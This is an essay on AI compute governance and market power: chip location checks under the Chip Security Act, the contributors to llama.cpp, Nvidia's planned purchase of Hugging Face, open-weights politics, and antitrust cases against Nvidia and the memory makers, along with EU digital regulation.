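A 2023 US executive order, revoked in 2025, required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold this high would leave out home computers entirely. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 30,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would need 96 days to reach it. One RTX 5090, which can do about 420 trillion such operations a second, would need 7,500 years at full speed.

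Sastry and colleagues describe possible uses that range from mild to intrusive. Cloud companies could report large training runs, and governments could keep an international register of AI chips. Other proposals would build enforcement into the hardware, for example by limiting how many chips can connect to one another, letting an authority enforce rules remotely, or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The paper does not recommend any one of them, and its contributors disagree about which are desirable. They warn that such measures could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and that some small models could be dangerous without much computing. The first safeguard they propose is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from such measures.

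### Proposals to check where chips are

Current US proposals are narrower than most of those ideas and aim to stop smuggling to China. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, originally proposed both tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, focuses on tracking chips' location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

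The committee's March 2026 text gives the commerce secretary up to a year to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden place, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Either inspections or signals from the chip itself could satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections may give smugglers time to move the evidence, and argues that inspections should be random, as nuclear inspections are. In mid-November Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a version that would begin by assessing the possible mechanisms in consultation with the public.

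A location check by signal resembles remote attestation. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and returns it. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km × round-trip time in seconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed up the signal, so a distant chip cannot appear close. Slow networks can cause false alarms. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline, which reveals that it is missing but not where it is.

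Nvidia has built optional location-verification software that uses the GPU's attestation features, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Reuters, 2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that compulsory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). They put nothing in writing, but the software's existence supports his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says prototypes already work on H100s.

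Even if the checks are feasible, they may be unwise. In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors and that there is no "good" secret backdoor (Taipei Times, 2025). A documented location check is not secret, but any added remote function gives attackers another target. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the commercial objection that foreign governments may avoid American chips if they suspect surveillance.

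### Doctorow's objection and the size of the target

Doctorow predicted that controls inside computers would fail against determined offenders and burden everyone else. TEE.fail supports the first prediction, since anyone holding a smuggled chip has physical access to it and time to attack it. But training a large model takes thousands of chips, along with buildings and electricity that are hard to hide, so a smuggler who wants to train one has more to conceal than someone copying a film.

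Whether a check breaks the second condition depends on what it does and whom it covers. A location check reports where a chip is and leaves the owner free to run any program, so it does not break the condition. Foster's original idea of preventing unlicensed chips from starting would break it. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and postpones more invasive measures until after a study.

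That exclusion matters because performance alone doesn't separate home chips from data-centre chips. An earlier bill text from the House Select Committee on China defined the covered chips by their export-control class, 3A090. The main test for that class multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit is 4,800. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, scores about 6,700 (420 × 16). A law that used this class without exempting consumer products would therefore require location checks in gaming cards like this one.

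A threshold based on the size of a training run or data centre avoids that problem for now. It would affect perhaps a few dozen companies, which can afford lawyers and inspections, but not people with home computers. GPLv3 makes a similar distinction by protecting buyers of consumer devices and excluding business equipment.

Better algorithms could put regulated abilities within reach of home computers. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a sixth every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 8 × 10²² after four years. Six RTX 5090s could perform that many in a year if arithmetic were the only limit. Regulators would then have to let the ability spread or lower the threshold until it covered home computers, and Doctorow's objection would apply in full. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the list of controlled technologies periodically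 and include algorithmic progress among the reasons that compute controls may stop working.

Large thresholds also give less protection to people who rent computing power. If a cloud company had to monitor what its customers run, a researcher with a small free software project could come under the same surveillance as a company training a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving monitoring, which could use attestation to confirm a fact about a job, such as its size, without revealing the program or data, but they think such techniques still need research.

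## Who controls the free software that runs AI models locally

People who run a model on their own computer avoid this kind of monitoring, since no cloud company handles the job. Many supporters of open-weight models also expect them to weaken the largest AI companies. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (2024) argued against this in a Nature article, *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*. They accepted that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a system. But training a large model and offering it to the public also takes data, labour, development frameworks and a great deal of computing power, and a few firms control most of these. They concluded that openness alone does not change who holds power in AI.

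Frameworks belong on that list even though PyTorch is free software. Meta created PyTorch and Google created its main early rival, TensorFlow. Both companies benefit when outsiders use their tools, because the outsiders' work fits each company's own systems and new employees arrive already trained. Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022, so it no longer governs the project alone, but it keeps these advantages.

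The *Nature* paper's argument is most convincing for large models that run in data centres. Someone who runs a small model at home needs enough memory but no cloud contract. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) asks who controls the software that makes this possible. Widder worked on both papers, so the newer one extends the earlier argument but does not test it independently.

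### How the study counted contributions

Lee and colleagues studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023, shortly after Meta released its LLaMA models. Meta's code relied on PyTorch and CUDA, so in practice it needed an expensive Nvidia card. Gerganov's program ran on a CPU and stored the weights at 4 bits each, so a model with 7 billion parameters took up about 3.5 GB, which fitted in a normal PC's memory. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models at home, use llama.cpp, so many people depend on it without knowing it.

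On the code-sharing site GitHub, developers propose changes to a program by submitting pull requests, and maintainers merge the ones they accept. Lee and colleagues collected the 7,681 pull requests that llama.cpp's maintainers merged between March 2023 and March 2026, about seven a day. They grouped the pull requests, mainly by the files each one changed, into code for particular hardware, support for particular models, tools that convert models into a format llama.cpp can load, server and example programs, and the core. A pull request could belong to several groups.

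Identifying the authors' employers was harder. The researchers first checked whether an author belonged to ggml-org, the project's own organisation on GitHub, because several core developers now name Hugging Face as their employer and would otherwise have been hard to tell apart from its other staff. For everyone else, they looked at the domain of the author's email address, then at the employer named in the author's profile. They labelled the author "unknown" if none of these was reliable, and checked conflicting evidence by hand.

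This method has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. A one-line correction counts as much as support for a new chip. The totals show where developers worked, but not how many people use the software or how much money anyone makes from it. Profiles are often blank, and those that are filled in list a developer's current employer, so the method can credit work from 2023 to a company the developer joined later.

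### Who does the work

Individual contributors wrote about 65% of the merged changes in llama.cpp's first quarters and about 30% by 2026. The core team and company employees wrote most of the rest. The drop shows that volunteers alone no longer maintain llama.cpp, but it doesn't necessarily mean they do less work. If a project grew from 200 changes a quarter to 1,000, for example, individuals' output would rise from 130 to 300 even as their share fell from 65% to 30%.

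The program has also expanded far beyond the CPU, and by March 2026 it had 17 backends, each of which runs a model's calculations on one kind of hardware. In 2024 the maintainers separated the hardware code from the model code and then gave each backend its own directory, so contributors could build and test each one separately. The maintainers still ask newcomers, in the project's guidelines, to support the CPU first, but most hardware work since the early months has gone into GPUs and other accelerators.

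| Backend | Merged changes | Share of downloads labelled by backend |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA (Nvidia) | about 800 | 24.3% |
| Metal (Apple) | about 420 | 8.7% |
| SYCL (Intel) | about 280 | 4.5% |
| CANN (Huawei) | about 130 | 6.3% |
| AMD | fewer than 130 | 5.5% |
| Qualcomm | fewer than 130 | 0.5% |

Nvidia leads in both columns, but by much less than in data centres, where Apple does not compete and Intel sells few accelerators. Download counts are a rough guide, because one person may download every new version and others build the program themselves. Even so, local AI seems to be a more open market for chip makers than cloud AI.

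The companies that make the models write very little of the code that supports them. Lee and colleagues studied 69 model families with at least five merged changes each and found that the median owner had written none of the changes supporting its own models. Owners wrote 6.7% of the changes to model code overall, the core team 34.4% and people of unknown affiliation 30.2%. Some of the people of unknown affiliation may work for model companies, but even if owners' employees wrote a quarter of that group's changes, the owners' share would only double, to about 14%.

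Each model family received a median of 5 changes from all authors, compared with 40 for each hardware backend. Lee and colleagues instead compare the 40 with the model owners' median of zero, which misleadingly makes chip makers look far more diligent. The 40 includes changes by everyone who worked on a backend, while the zero covers only the model's owner. Models probably also need less upkeep than backends once they work.

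Whoever writes this code affects how soon people can use a new model at home. A developer can publish weights the day it announces a model, but if the design is new, llama.cpp cannot run it until someone adds support. IBM avoids the wait by having an employee in the project work on its Granite models. Most other developers leave adding support to the core team and volunteers, who decide which models to support first.

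### How AMD and Nvidia use the shared code

Nvidia's engineers write only a small part of the CUDA backend. Its most active contributor is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who works on it in a personal capacity. Nvidia therefore gets a fast, popular program for its cards largely through other people's work.

AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads benefit from that work too. When someone builds llama.cpp for an AMD card, a short file replaces CUDA function names with AMD's equivalents, and Moore Threads does the same for its system, MUSA. An improvement to the CUDA backend can then reach all three brands with little extra effort. The CUDA licence restricts translating Nvidia's compiled output, but this method works on llama.cpp's source code instead. However, AMD and Moore Threads depend on code that others write with Nvidia's cards in mind. If a maintainer uses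 a new CUDA feature that AMD has no equivalent for, AMD has to supply a substitute.

Nvidia now contributes more to the Vulkan backend, which is meant to run on every manufacturer's graphics cards. Its share of merged Vulkan changes began to rise steeply at the end of 2024 and reached about half by 2026. One Nvidia engineer added support for a Vulkan extension that speeds up matrix calculations but works only with Nvidia's drivers and hardware. Another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all manufacturers' cards could follow. Lee and colleagues conclude that Nvidia is steering the neutral alternative towards its own chips.

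The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. It covers one such change in detail and does not show how many of Nvidia's contributions help only Nvidia's cards. Code for an optional extension sits beside the general code, which still runs on other cards. llama.cpp also added support for the cross-vendor extension the same month. AMD and Intel owners benefit too when an Nvidia engineer fixes a general fault. The greater risk is dependence on one company. If it does half the work on a backend, its cards will probably get the most testing, and progress could slow sharply if it withdrew.

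The results so far are good for the friend in the translation example, who owns another brand of card. If the program used llama.cpp and the card had enough memory, the friend could run the adapted model through the Vulkan backend.

### From an independent company to Nvidia

Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, in June 2023 to pay for the work, with backing from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The money kept the project independent for a time, but the company had no clear way to earn more. In February 2026 ggml.ai joined Hugging Face, which hired Gerganov and the core team. They kept llama.cpp under the MIT licence, a permissive free software licence.

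Hugging Face had little reason to close the project. It earns money mainly by selling companies managed versions of its platform, so it gains when more people find, convert and run open models through its site. Its investors included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, which compete with one another but all benefited from a shared site that none of them owned. According to a January 2026 newspaper report that Lee and colleagues cite, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it did not want a single dominant investor.

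That September, Hugging Face agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) gave the price as $12,930,300,000 and wrote that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had approached him. About $11.9 billion will go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion is for shares to retain employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). On 4 December the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, and Delangue said that Nvidia's recent changes of leadership had not derailed it. Regulators still have to approve the purchase, and the US Justice Department is asking how it would affect competition, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

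Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that developers could choose their own frameworks, cloud providers and chips. He also wrote that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on the site or deploy models through it. The promises are clear, but the announcement sets no time limit on them and names nobody who could enforce them. Nvidia could also keep them while favouring its own chips in milder ways, such as testing new models on them first or showing visitors the Nvidia version of a file by default.

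Nvidia made a similar promise after buying SchedMD in 2025. SchedMD develops Slurm, a free program that divides work among users on many supercomputers. Some AI specialists worried about losing access to Slurm, and Nvidia promised to keep it open, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The purchase is too recent to show how Nvidia treats such a project once public attention fades.

Nvidia has reasons both to favour its own chips and to keep Hugging Face open to others. Chip sales matter far more to it than anything Hugging Face could earn. At its latest quarterly rate, a 1% rise in revenue would bring in about $4.6 billion a year, more than a third of the purchase price, so a small push towards Nvidia's cards could pay for itself. But Nvidia also sells more chips when more people use open models, and Hugging Face, whose site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models,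 attracts those people because it serves everyone. Obvious discrimination would give AMD, Google and others a reason to support a rival site. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to shut out other chips, but gradual changes to defaults and priorities would be harder for outsiders to notice or prove.

### What the MIT licence protects

The MIT licence allows anyone to use, copy, change and sell the software, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence. The licence has no expiry date, so if a future owner released only closed versions, everyone could keep using the last free one. Developers could also start a fork, an independent version that begins with the same code, without permission from Gerganov, Hugging Face or Nvidia.

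Forks have rescued projects after a change of ownership or terms, and the possibility of a fork can also restrain an owner. Oracle acquired the OpenOffice office suite when it bought Sun Microsystems in 2010, and many of the suite's developers left that year to create LibreOffice. In 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, dropped the software's open source licence. Within about a week, engineers from Amazon, Google, Oracle and other companies were building a fork called Valkey.

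But the licence covers only the code, and a project needs much more to stay useful.

| What a fork needs | Can it copy this from llama.cpp or Hugging Face? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | Someone has to maintain it |
| Core developers | No | Someone has to hire or replace them |
| GGUF, the file format for models | Yes | Someone has to keep it compatible with later versions |
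| The models on Hugging Face | Mostly, if their licences allow it | Someone has to pay for storage and downloads |
| Name, web address and default settings | No | Users have to find the fork and switch |

Staff are the largest expense of maintaining a fork. To keep up with llama.cpp, developers would have to review about seven changes a day, each of which might affect any of 17 backends. Ten engineers at $300,000 a year, the salary in the earlier example of a company leaving Nvidia, would cost $3 million a year. AMD or Intel could easily afford that, but volunteers could not. Iwan Kawrakow, who designed many of llama.cpp's compressed number formats, maintains a small fork called ik_llama.cpp, but it fully supports only CPUs and Nvidia cards. A fork without many paid developers would probably lose support for the less common chips first, although the owners of those chips need a neutral project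 most.

The default download path is easier to change, but few people are likely to do so. llama.cpp can fetch a model by name, and it looks on Hugging Face unless the user changes a setting to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Zittrain argued that one or two extra clicks are enough to put most people off. Lee and colleagues write that Hugging Face is close to becoming an "obligatory passage point", a place that everyone in a field has to go through. It isn't one yet, since Ollama has its own collection of models. But a new site would need a lot of storage to replace Hugging Face, whose 3 million models would take up 15 petabytes (15 million GB) if they averaged only 5 GB each.

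File formats raise a similar problem. A GGUF file contains a model's weights and the information a program needs to interpret them. The specification is public, and any program may read the files. But most developers publish models in Hugging Face's layout, and a script in llama.cpp converts them to GGUF. If Hugging Face changed its layout, the developers of a llama.cpp fork would have to update their converter, just as Nouveau's volunteers have to adapt when Nvidia changes its firmware.

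Unlike the GNU General Public License, the MIT licence also lets Nvidia, or any other company, add its own improvements to llama.cpp and distribute the result as a closed program. The MIT licence does not expressly cover patents, whereas the Apache 2.0 licence that Amazon uses for TorchNeuron does. A rival that forked llama.cpp would therefore have a clear right to the code but less certainty about any patents on the methods in it.

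Linux's licence also allows forks, but Linux has further protection because its maintainers work for many competing companies. If one company lost interest or tried to favour its own products, the others could carry on. Most of llama.cpp's core developers already work for a single company, and Nvidia would become their employer if the sale goes through. Lee and colleagues suggest public funding for this kind of maintenance, among other measures.

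### The open-weights letter and the reply about CUDA

Hugging Face signed the open-weights letter that Huang posted in July 2026, six weeks before the sale. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed a report that some US officials wanted to limit the use of Chinese open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Its signers argued that open weights keep customers from being "locked into a single provider" and create competition among cloud companies, chip makers and applications as well as model developers. They acknowledged that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They also asked the government to widen access to computing power and pay for shared datasets and tools.

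OpenAI and Google were not among the original 25 signers, but both soon joined. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that there were 235 signers by 2 August. Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

An Anthropic engineer replied sarcastically on X, looking forward to the day when CUDA and Windows would be open source too. 红茶 (2026), in *英伟达微软挺开源AI遭反呛*, reported the remark and called it a false comparison, because a company can support open models without giving away its other products. The engineer also had an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic makes its money from closed models. Anthropic's formal position was milder, and Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wrote that the company had never advocated banning open models and that those without dangerous capabilities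 were a public good.

The reply fails as an argument against open weights. A company's reasons for opening one product are not wrong just because its other products are closed, and the charge does not apply to signers such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which are best known for free software. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, accepted the letter's case for open weights but objected to its focus on American leadership.

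The reply does expose a gap in the signers' claim about lock-in. A customer with an open model can leave the company that trained it, but if the program around the model uses custom CUDA kernels, the customer still has to pay to leave Nvidia. The signers asked for nothing that would change this. Nvidia also has a financial reason to want openness only in the model layer. A business with $100,000 to spend on AI might pay $40,000 for access to a closed model. If an equally good open model is free, the business can spend all $100,000 on computing, much of it on Nvidia's chips.

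Windows is a weaker example than CUDA because PC owners can usually replace it with Linux, and llama.cpp runs on both. Owners of Nvidia cards can replace some of the software, but CUDA programs still need Nvidia's closed user-space driver.

llama.cpp is the best evidence for the signers' position. Volunteers could move LLaMA from Nvidia's cards to ordinary processors, and later expand llama.cpp to 17 backends, because its developers had the models' weights. Outsiders cannot do the same for Anthropic's Claude or the closed models of OpenAI and Google, because only those companies and their partners decide which chips the models run on.

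## Competition cases and duties to interoperate

Nvidia can lawfully hold most of the accelerator market and charge about four times what a chip costs to make, the ratio its reported margin implies. Companies usually break competition law only when they also shut out rivals by means other than a better or cheaper product. Proving that can take a decade, so the EU has added rules that bind some large companies without proof of abuse.

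### What an authority has to prove

An authority that accuses a company of abusing its power has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, and identify conduct that excludes rivals. The usual test for a market asks whether a company that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. Some customers would leave, so the rise pays only if the share of sales lost stays below a limit:

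largest affordable loss = price rise ÷ (price rise + profit margin)

At Nvidia's reported margin of 75%, the limit is 5 ÷ (5 + 75), or 6.25%. If a 5% price rise would move more than 6.25% of GPU purchases to Google's TPUs, the market has to include TPUs. The test is known to mislead when a monopolist already charges as much as its customers will pay, because it would lose sales with any further increase and so can appear to face plenty of competition. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that DuPont's very profitable cellophane competed with other wrappings.

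How the market is defined matters a great deal for Nvidia in the US. Its chips provide just over 60% of the world's AI computing power if the total includes chips that Google keeps for itself, and it probably receives 80–90% of spending on accelerators. In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand thought that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly and doubted that 60% or 64% was. EU courts normally presume dominance from a 50% market share, so Nvidia would probably count as dominant in Europe under either measure.

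The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that charging monopoly prices is not unlawful in itself, because the prospect of high profits encourages companies to take risks. EU law forbids unfairly high prices, but authorities seldom bring such cases, partly because a fair price is hard to determine. Most conduct cases instead concern tied sales, exclusive contracts or a refusal to supply something that rivals need.

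Mergers and price-fixing have different tests. An authority can oppose a merger that is likely to reduce competition even if neither company has done anything wrong. In a price-fixing case, the accuser has to show that rivals made an agreement, but not that any of them is dominant.

### The US inquiry into Nvidia

The US Justice Department began examining Nvidia under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. The inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan, who relayed a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The department declined to comment. CNBC separately confirmed that the department was asking about Hugging Face, but did not confirm the specific questions (EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026)). An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing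 and may never lead to a lawsuit.

Officials reportedly want to know whether Nvidia would use Hugging Face to "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. A close precedent is Nvidia's 2020 agreement to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors license. The Federal Trade Commission, the other US competition authority, sued in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to undermine those competitors. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

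Nvidia's rivals depend less on Hugging Face than on Arm, because a chip maker can't quickly replace a processor design, while anyone can copy most open models to another site. So the department would have to show that control of Hugging Face's defaults and audience would be enough to harm competition. It would also have to convince a federal court. It failed to do that in 2018, when it tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, which was also a company in a neighbouring layer. Stan also reports that Nvidia is discussing a takeover of, or a larger investment in, Reflection AI, which makes open models.

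The department is also examining whether Nvidia structured its $20 billion deal with Groq as a licence and a set of job offers to avoid a merger review. It has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could seek fines, but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal (Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). The maximum penalty for failing to report a merger was about $53,000 a day in 2025, or roughly $19 million a year, a tenth of 1% of the deal's value. The case is also hard to prove because, as Stanciuc notes, merger law generally depends on whether control of a company changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control.

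The most serious allegation, according to 鲍, who also cites Reuters, is one officials are still asking about: whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Such offers could exclude rivals. Suppose a cloud company wants 10,000 GPUs, and Nvidia offers 6,000, or all 10,000 if the company also buys Nvidia's switches. If the company expects to earn $5,000 from each GPU, the extra 4,000 are worth $20 million to it. Another maker's switches would have to be $20 million cheaper to win the order, even if they were just as good.

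Lawyers call it tying when a seller makes customers buy one product to get another. A court would ask whether GPUs and switches are separate products and whether customers had a real choice. Nvidia has a good argument for its NVL72 rack, because parts designed together may work better together. That argument would not cover a customer who wanted only GPUs and had to buy switches to get them. So far the public evidence consists of reports based on unnamed sources, and a case would need contracts, emails or customer testimony.

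### Nvidia's support for smaller cloud companies

Nvidia has put more than $170 billion at risk to support AI cloud companies and other large customers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Up to $164.5 billion of this consists of guarantees and other commitments, such as promises to pay landlords if a tenant defaults or to buy computing capacity, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang*. Another $7 billion or more is money Nvidia has invested, or agreed to invest, directly. Nvidia also holds $99 billion in shares of companies that buy its chips.

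A loan guarantee can work like a discount. Suppose a cloud company borrows $1 billion to buy accelerators, and Nvidia's guarantee lowers the interest rate from 12% to 7%. The company saves $50 million a year, or $200 million over four years, so a rival without the money to offer guarantees would have to sell equally good chips for about $800 million to match the deal. Discounts are usually lawful and good for customers. Nvidia's support could become unlawful if it required cloud companies to buy only Nvidia's chips, or if it covered so many buyers that rivals could not sell enough to develop competing products. The size of the commitments doesn't show whether either is true.

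Nvidia seems to take the legal risk seriously. In late August 2026 it reportedly halted the agreements that gave it a share of cloud companies' rental revenue, less than two months after introducing them (The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears*, 2026). Two days later, LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported that Nvidia's financing schemes exposed it to a possible lawsuit. Faisal's *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia's interim chief executive promised to take a "very strong look" at future financing, and senators introduced a bill to make companies disclose AI funding deals. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive shortly afterwards, so that promise may not bind the company.

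Disclosure would be a mild and probably useful remedy, since it would show how much of the demand for Nvidia's chips depends on Nvidia's own money. A ban on guarantees would be riskier. Faisal reports that CoreWeave, one of the largest of these cloud companies, paid $846 million in interest in a single quarter, more than twice its adjusted operating income. If such companies failed, more of the world's accelerators could end up with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

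### The French and Chinese cases

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, later opened a case on Nvidia itself, and in 2024 it published a study that warned about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. In July 2026, Umberto Berkani, the authority's head of investigations, said the inquiry was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Under the French procedure, investigators set out formal objections, the company replies, and a separate panel decides. The panel can order changes and impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, which would be about five weeks of Nvidia's sales at its latest quarterly rate.

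If the case is about CUDA, the authority will have to explain why Nvidia's refusal to open it is an abuse. EU courts have usually required proof that rivals cannot compete without the thing a dominant company withholds. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed that rule in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using apps on car screens. It held that a dominant company with a platform built for other companies' apps may have to let a new app work with it, even if the app could survive without access. Google could refuse only for a good reason, such as security.

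CUDA resembles Android Auto because Nvidia invites outsiders to write programs for it. But those programs already work on Nvidia's chips, whereas AMD would be asking to run them on competing chips. The decision therefore helps a complaint about CUDA but does not settle it.

China has gone further than France, though on a different issue. Its market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia did not tie its GPUs to Mellanox's equipment and kept them working with other makers' equipment. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken these conditions and China's competition law. It gave few details and made the announcement during trade talks with the United States, so the finding is weak evidence about Nvidia's conduct. The conditions are still a useful model for addressing the networking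 allegation in the United States.

### The memory-price lawsuit

In June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five US states sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, accusing them of conspiring to restrict the supply of ordinary memory. In mid-November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026). The ruling means only that the allegations, if true, would plausibly show an illegal agreement. The companies' formal answers are due on 7 December, and the first conference to plan the case is set for 12 January 2027.

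The plaintiffs have no direct evidence of an agreement. Companies in a market with three suppliers may lawfully watch and copy one another, so the plaintiffs have to point to behaviour that would make little sense without a deal. Wise accepted some of their arguments and rejected others, as LitNews reports:

| Allegation | The judge's view at this stage |
|---|---|
| All three moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory | Not enough alone, since that memory was more profitable |
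| All three signed long contracts for high-bandwidth memory and did not expand ordinary memory despite record prices | Suggests an agreement |
| All three decided within one quarter to stop making mainstream DDR4 memory | Suggests an agreement |
| All three began asking customers nearly identical questions in January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement |
| All three stopped making older DDR3 memory | Rejected, because Micron kept producing it |
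| Executives met at industry conferences | Given no weight without evidence of what they exchanged |

The companies asked customers how they planned to use the memory they were ordering, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026). They argued that booming AI demand explained everything. Wise replied that the questions began years after the boom did. The questions may have been innocent, because a supplier short of memory has reason to check whether customers are hoarding it.

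Past cases offer some support to each side. Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million, while Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating. But in 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against all three over supply cuts in 2016–2018. According to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*, the companies called the new case a "repackaged version" of that one, and Wise disagreed.

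People who bought a PC from a shop generally cannot claim damages under federal competition law for the memory inside it, because they did not buy from the chip makers. They can ask a federal court to stop the conduct and claim damages under some state laws, so the suit relies on both federal and state law. A win would compensate some buyers and might make one manufacturer more willing to expand while the others hold back. It would not quickly increase the supply of memory, because new factories take years to build.

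### The EU's rules for gatekeepers

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, regulators don't have to prove abuse. The act applies to ten kinds of digital service, including operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A company normally becomes a "gatekeeper" for a service if it has a market value of at least €75 billion (or annual EU revenue of €7.5 billion), plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It then has six months to comply. The Commission can fine gatekeepers up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches.

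Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to allow other companies' apps and app stores on their phone systems, let people remove most pre-installed apps, and give other companies free access to the phone features that their own products use. Apple opened the iPhone to other stores in the EU, but it still checks every app they carry and has introduced new fees for developers. In March 2025 the European Commission told Apple how to open nine features, such as notifications on smartwatches, to other makers' devices, on a timetable running through 2026. Apple challenged that order in court. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside its store.

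In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings on how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. It set itself a six-month deadline. Such access would let an independent assistant built on an open-weight model respond to a spoken command or act inside other apps, as Google's assistant can.

The Act may also limit Google's plan to verify Android developers. It allows gatekeepers to protect a phone's security only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Google would have to explain why its 24-hour delay is not enough and why it also needs to know who wrote the app.

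The Act comes closest to restoring the second condition, that a machine's owner decides what runs on it, but only for apps, not for operating systems. Chips and programming systems such as CUDA are not among the ten kinds of service it covers, so the Commission would need new legislation to apply these duties to Nvidia's main business.

The Digital Markets Act covers cloud computing, but its numerical thresholds for gatekeepers suit consumer services better than services sold to companies. In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for cloud computing even though their cloud services did not meet the thresholds. It aimed to finish both in about a year. In a third investigation, which it expected to take up to 18 months, the Commission is examining whether the Act's duties address the obstacles that cloud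 customers face, such as bundled services and poor interoperability.

### Leaving a cloud provider

The EU's Data Act covers cloud companies of every size, with some exceptions, and has applied since 12 September 2025. Customers can leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to help them move, or up to seven months if a faster move is technically impossible. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge no more than the move costs it, and after that it may not charge for the move.

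Rented servers and storage are fairly similar everywhere, so their providers must take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results after switching. Providers of more specialised services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. Providers do not have to hand over trade secrets or rebuild their service on a rival's system.

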